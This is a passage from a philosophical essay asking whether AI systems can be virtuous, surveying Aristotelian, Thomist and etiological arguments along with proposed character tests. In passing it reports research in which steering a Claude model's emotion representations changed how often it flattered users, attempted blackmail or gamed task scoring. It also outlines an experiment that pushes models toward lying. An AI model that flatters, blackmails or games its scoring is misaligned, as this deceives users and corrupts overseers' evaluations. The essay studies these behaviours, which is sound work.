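An Aristotelian would say that both repairs leave out the agent. Two volunteers might hand out equal shares of food, one because she cares about fairness and the other because his boss is watching. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, uses Robert Audi's terms for this difference. Both volunteers act "in accordance with" virtue, but only the first acts "from" it. For Aristotle, a person acts from virtue only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does it from a firm and unchanging character.

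This requirement rules out the gang's program, which doesn't care about anyone's good. It may also rule out every other AI system. Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp concluded in 2022 that AI systems can behave virtuously but can't genuinely be virtuous. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) says their reason is that robotic AI lacks right feeling, choice and practical wisdom.

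Tabaczek reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Thomas Aquinas. He first defines a virtue minimally, as a stable and reliable disposition that perfects one of an agent's powers. A text-correction program that learned to handle irregular verbs missing from its dictionary might have a virtue in this sense. In the full sense, moral virtue also involves emotions and an end that belongs to the agent by nature. Tabaczek holds that a program imposes an AI system's goals from outside. He suggests we might still speak of "machine" prudence or "machine" justice if we explain how they differ from the human virtues.

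The outside origin of a goal can't be decisive by itself because, as Zare points out, humans also learn what to value from others. Zare adds that what matters is how firmly a value shapes the way an agent perceives and plans. Tabaczek also relies on the premise that the ultimate end of human life is the contemplation of God. Someone who accepts this premise has a strong reason to deny that machines share our virtues, but the argument won't persuade others.

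Schuurman (2023), in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems fail two conditions on moral responsibility that he finds in Aristotle. An agent must have a choice about what it does and be aware of what it is doing. Schuurman thinks AI systems lack choice because, once training has set a network's weights, its inputs determine its outputs. He thinks they lack awareness because they merely calculate, like a spreadsheet.

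The argument about choice may prove too much, because it implies that people lack choice too if human brains follow deterministic laws. Many philosophers think we can be responsible even if our brains do follow such laws. The argument about awareness is more promising, but comparing a network to a spreadsheet assumes that calculation can't produce awareness, which a defender of AI virtue would dispute.

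### Nice teenagers

Groff and Symons focus on practical wisdom. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn good habits by training on a large set of praiseworthy decisions. Borrowing a comparison from the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, they say it would then have the morality of a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing but can't always work out what it is.

Groff and Symons imagine that you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. Then you get a chance to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life, but going would mean staying away overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. A wise adult might see that breaking this one is forgivable, though breaking a promise to look after the colleague's child would not be. Groff and Symons hold that no rule settles such cases in advance. If engineers trained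 a system on examples of keeping promises and also on examples of pursuing what matters in life, it would need some way to rank the two. If more training supplied the ranking, the same question would arise about that training.

Part of this argument concerns existing systems. Groff and Symons discuss Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that could follow a set of rules but couldn't decide between them when they conflicted. Developers now at least ask models to make such decisions. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and according to *Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics*, it contains many rules, heuristics and constraints that the model is expected to weigh against each other. The post questions whether this captures virtue ethics, because the constitution starts from individual principles. A model that weighs considerations also may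 not weigh them wisely.

The other part of the argument is meant to apply to any possible machine. Groff and Symons think practical wisdom can't consist in any regular pattern of responses, however complex. A trained network doesn't have to follow a rule that anyone could state, but its outputs still follow from its inputs and weights in a regular way, at least as probabilities. But the same seems true of a human brain, if brains obey the laws of physics. Groff and Symons accept that their view conflicts with any metaphysics built on regular sequences, and they recommend an Aristotelian metaphysics of powers instead. So a reader who thinks wise people's brains obey ordinary physical laws can reject the argument without knowing anything about AI.

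### Virtue by proxy

If machines can't have virtues, perhaps they can carry out those of their makers. Schuurman calls this "virtue-by-proxy". A humble programmer expects to make mistakes, so she writes extensive error checks, and the program's behavior reflects her humility. A car could likewise drive as a courteous person would.

With current training methods, it is less clear whose virtues the system has. Schuurman says that when people rate a model's answers during training, the virtues come from the raters rather than the programmers. But if most raters prefer soothing answers to frank ones simply because the soothing ones are pleasant to read, they aren't choosing out of kindness, and it would be misleading to call the model's soothing manner kindness by proxy.

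The makers' character also doesn't guarantee how the system behaves, or vice versa. A greedy company might design a very polite debt-collecting chatbot because politeness gets more people to pay. Schuurman himself expects virtue-by-proxy to have very limited practical use, partly because computers handle only what we can quantify. He insists that moral responsibility remains with people.

In *Artificial Moral Characters* (2026), Noller holds that virtue depends on embodied agency, emotion and practical judgment. The paper introduces "Artificial Moral Character" as a heuristic tool for analyzing how people put their moral commitments into technical systems through design, alignment and governance. On this view, alignment is a continuing practice of human responsibility rather than a property of the machine.

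Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that Anthropic's appeals to virtue ethics may obscure who has power over an AI system's behavior and who is accountable for it. If the debt-collecting chatbot threatens someone, calling this a character flaw could distract from the company that chose its goals. Noller's proposal avoids this risk because it treats the chatbot's "character" as a record of what people decided.

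### Character or compliance?

Zare asks what a machine would need inside it to have a character of its own. The starting point is research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which changing the model's internal representations of emotion concepts altered how often it flattered users, attempted blackmail or exploited flaws in how its tasks were scored. These representations affect what the model does, but Zare doesn't infer that it feels anything or has a lasting character. Character would require three more things:

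- **Stakes.** Some internal variables must affect the system's continued operation and change how it acts. A robot can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but not a battery that is actually empty.
- **A history.** Past events must change how the system evaluates new ones. A log that it can search isn't enough.
- **A model of itself.** This has to connect its history with lasting values that a new prompt can't simply replace.

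Zare thinks that current language models lack a character in this sense. Part of Zare's evidence is a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which found directions in models' internal activity that engineers can use to monitor and adjust the models' character traits. Zare takes this to suggest that a model's persona is a setting that others control rather than a commitment that the model maintains. The inference is weak, because drugs and brain injuries can also change a person's character. It matters more how well a trait holds up when nobody is directly adjusting it.

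The account also includes practical wisdom. In Zare's notation, a system in state *x* with a policy π takes the action *a* = π(*x*, *ĉ*), where *ĉ* is its estimate of the situation it is in. Part of being wise is making *ĉ* accurate. Suppose two chatbots have the same policy of being gentle with frightened people and blunt with curious ones. A patient asks about survival rates in a flat, factual tone. Only one chatbot recognizes that she is frightened, so they answer differently. The notation is useful for separating a mistaken estimate from a bad policy, but it doesn't determine how gentle or blunt a chatbot should be. Zare says that this standard has to come from independent ethical judgment.

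The account is most useful for telling character from mere compliance. A model may be honest in every test because it has a stable disposition to be honest, or because something about the tests triggers honest answers. Zare proposes an experiment, which could go like this:

1. Choose two models that are equally honest in ordinary tests, one trained to be honest and the other merely prompted to be.
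2. Push both toward lying for a sustained period by changing their internal activity.
3. Stop pushing, and test them in similar situations that don't repeat the original prompt or offer the original reward.
4. Compare how far each recovers.

If both models told the truth 98% of the time at first, and afterward the trained model returns to 97% but the prompted one only to 70%, the trained model has the more stable disposition. If both return to 97%, the experiment hasn't told them apart. (Zare stresses that a comparison is essential because almost any system drifts back when the pushing stops.)

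Stability alone isn't virtue, since a committed liar might return to lying just as reliably. Zare says that the same internal organization that makes virtue possible also makes vice possible. Giving the gang's program stakes, a history and a model of itself would make it a vicious agent rather than a harmless tool. Someone also has to judge whether a change is a loss of character or a sign of wisdom. A good person who hears a good argument should sometimes change her mind, so Zare proposes a longer experiment that would look for commitments that are stable but open to revision.

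### What is good for a detector?

Aristotle connects virtue with flourishing, so a machine's virtues might be grounded in what is good for the machine. Ohlhorst finds this suggestion in Choi's comments on Simion and Kelp. A system that fulfills its etiological function brings about its own continued use and survival, much as an animal survives by exercising its capacities well. The traits that help the system do this would be its virtues. Ohlhorst replies that this account leaves out well-being.

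The reply seems right. A hospital might keep its tumor detector running for 20 years or replace it after two. It is hard to see how the longer period would be better for the detector, although it might be better for the company that collects the license fees. It is also hard to say whether the copy or the program would benefit, since deleting one of a thousand copies ends that copy's use but barely affects the program's survival.

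But many people think that a tree can do well or badly although it feels nothing, and this makes the reply harder to defend. John Basl and Ronald Sandler developed the problem in *The Good of Non-sentient Entities* (2013). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tree has a good of its own, since drought is bad for the tree itself and not just for people who like its shade.
2. The best explanation is etiological. Natural selection gave the tree's parts and processes their ends, and what is good for the tree is what serves those ends.
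3. An organism that engineers build in a laboratory can have ends through selection too, so it also has a good.
4. Ordinary artifacts can have such ends as well, so they also have a good of their own.

Basl and Sandler regard the last step as an unwelcome consequence of the view. One could avoid it by denying that trees have a good and saying that only beings with feelings can do well or badly. One could also try to distinguish trees from detectors on the grounds that a tree repairs and maintains itself, while a detector depends on technicians. But Basl and Sandler explain why drought is bad for a tree by appealing to selection rather than self-repair, so anyone who makes this distinction needs a different explanation.

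Suppose we accept that a tumor detector flourishes, in a minimal sense, when it does what things of its kind have been selected for. Its accuracy would then be a virtue because it contributes to the detector's own good. The gang's program would flourish in the same sense by finding victims, since the gang selected it for that, and its skill at detecting loneliness would be a virtue too.
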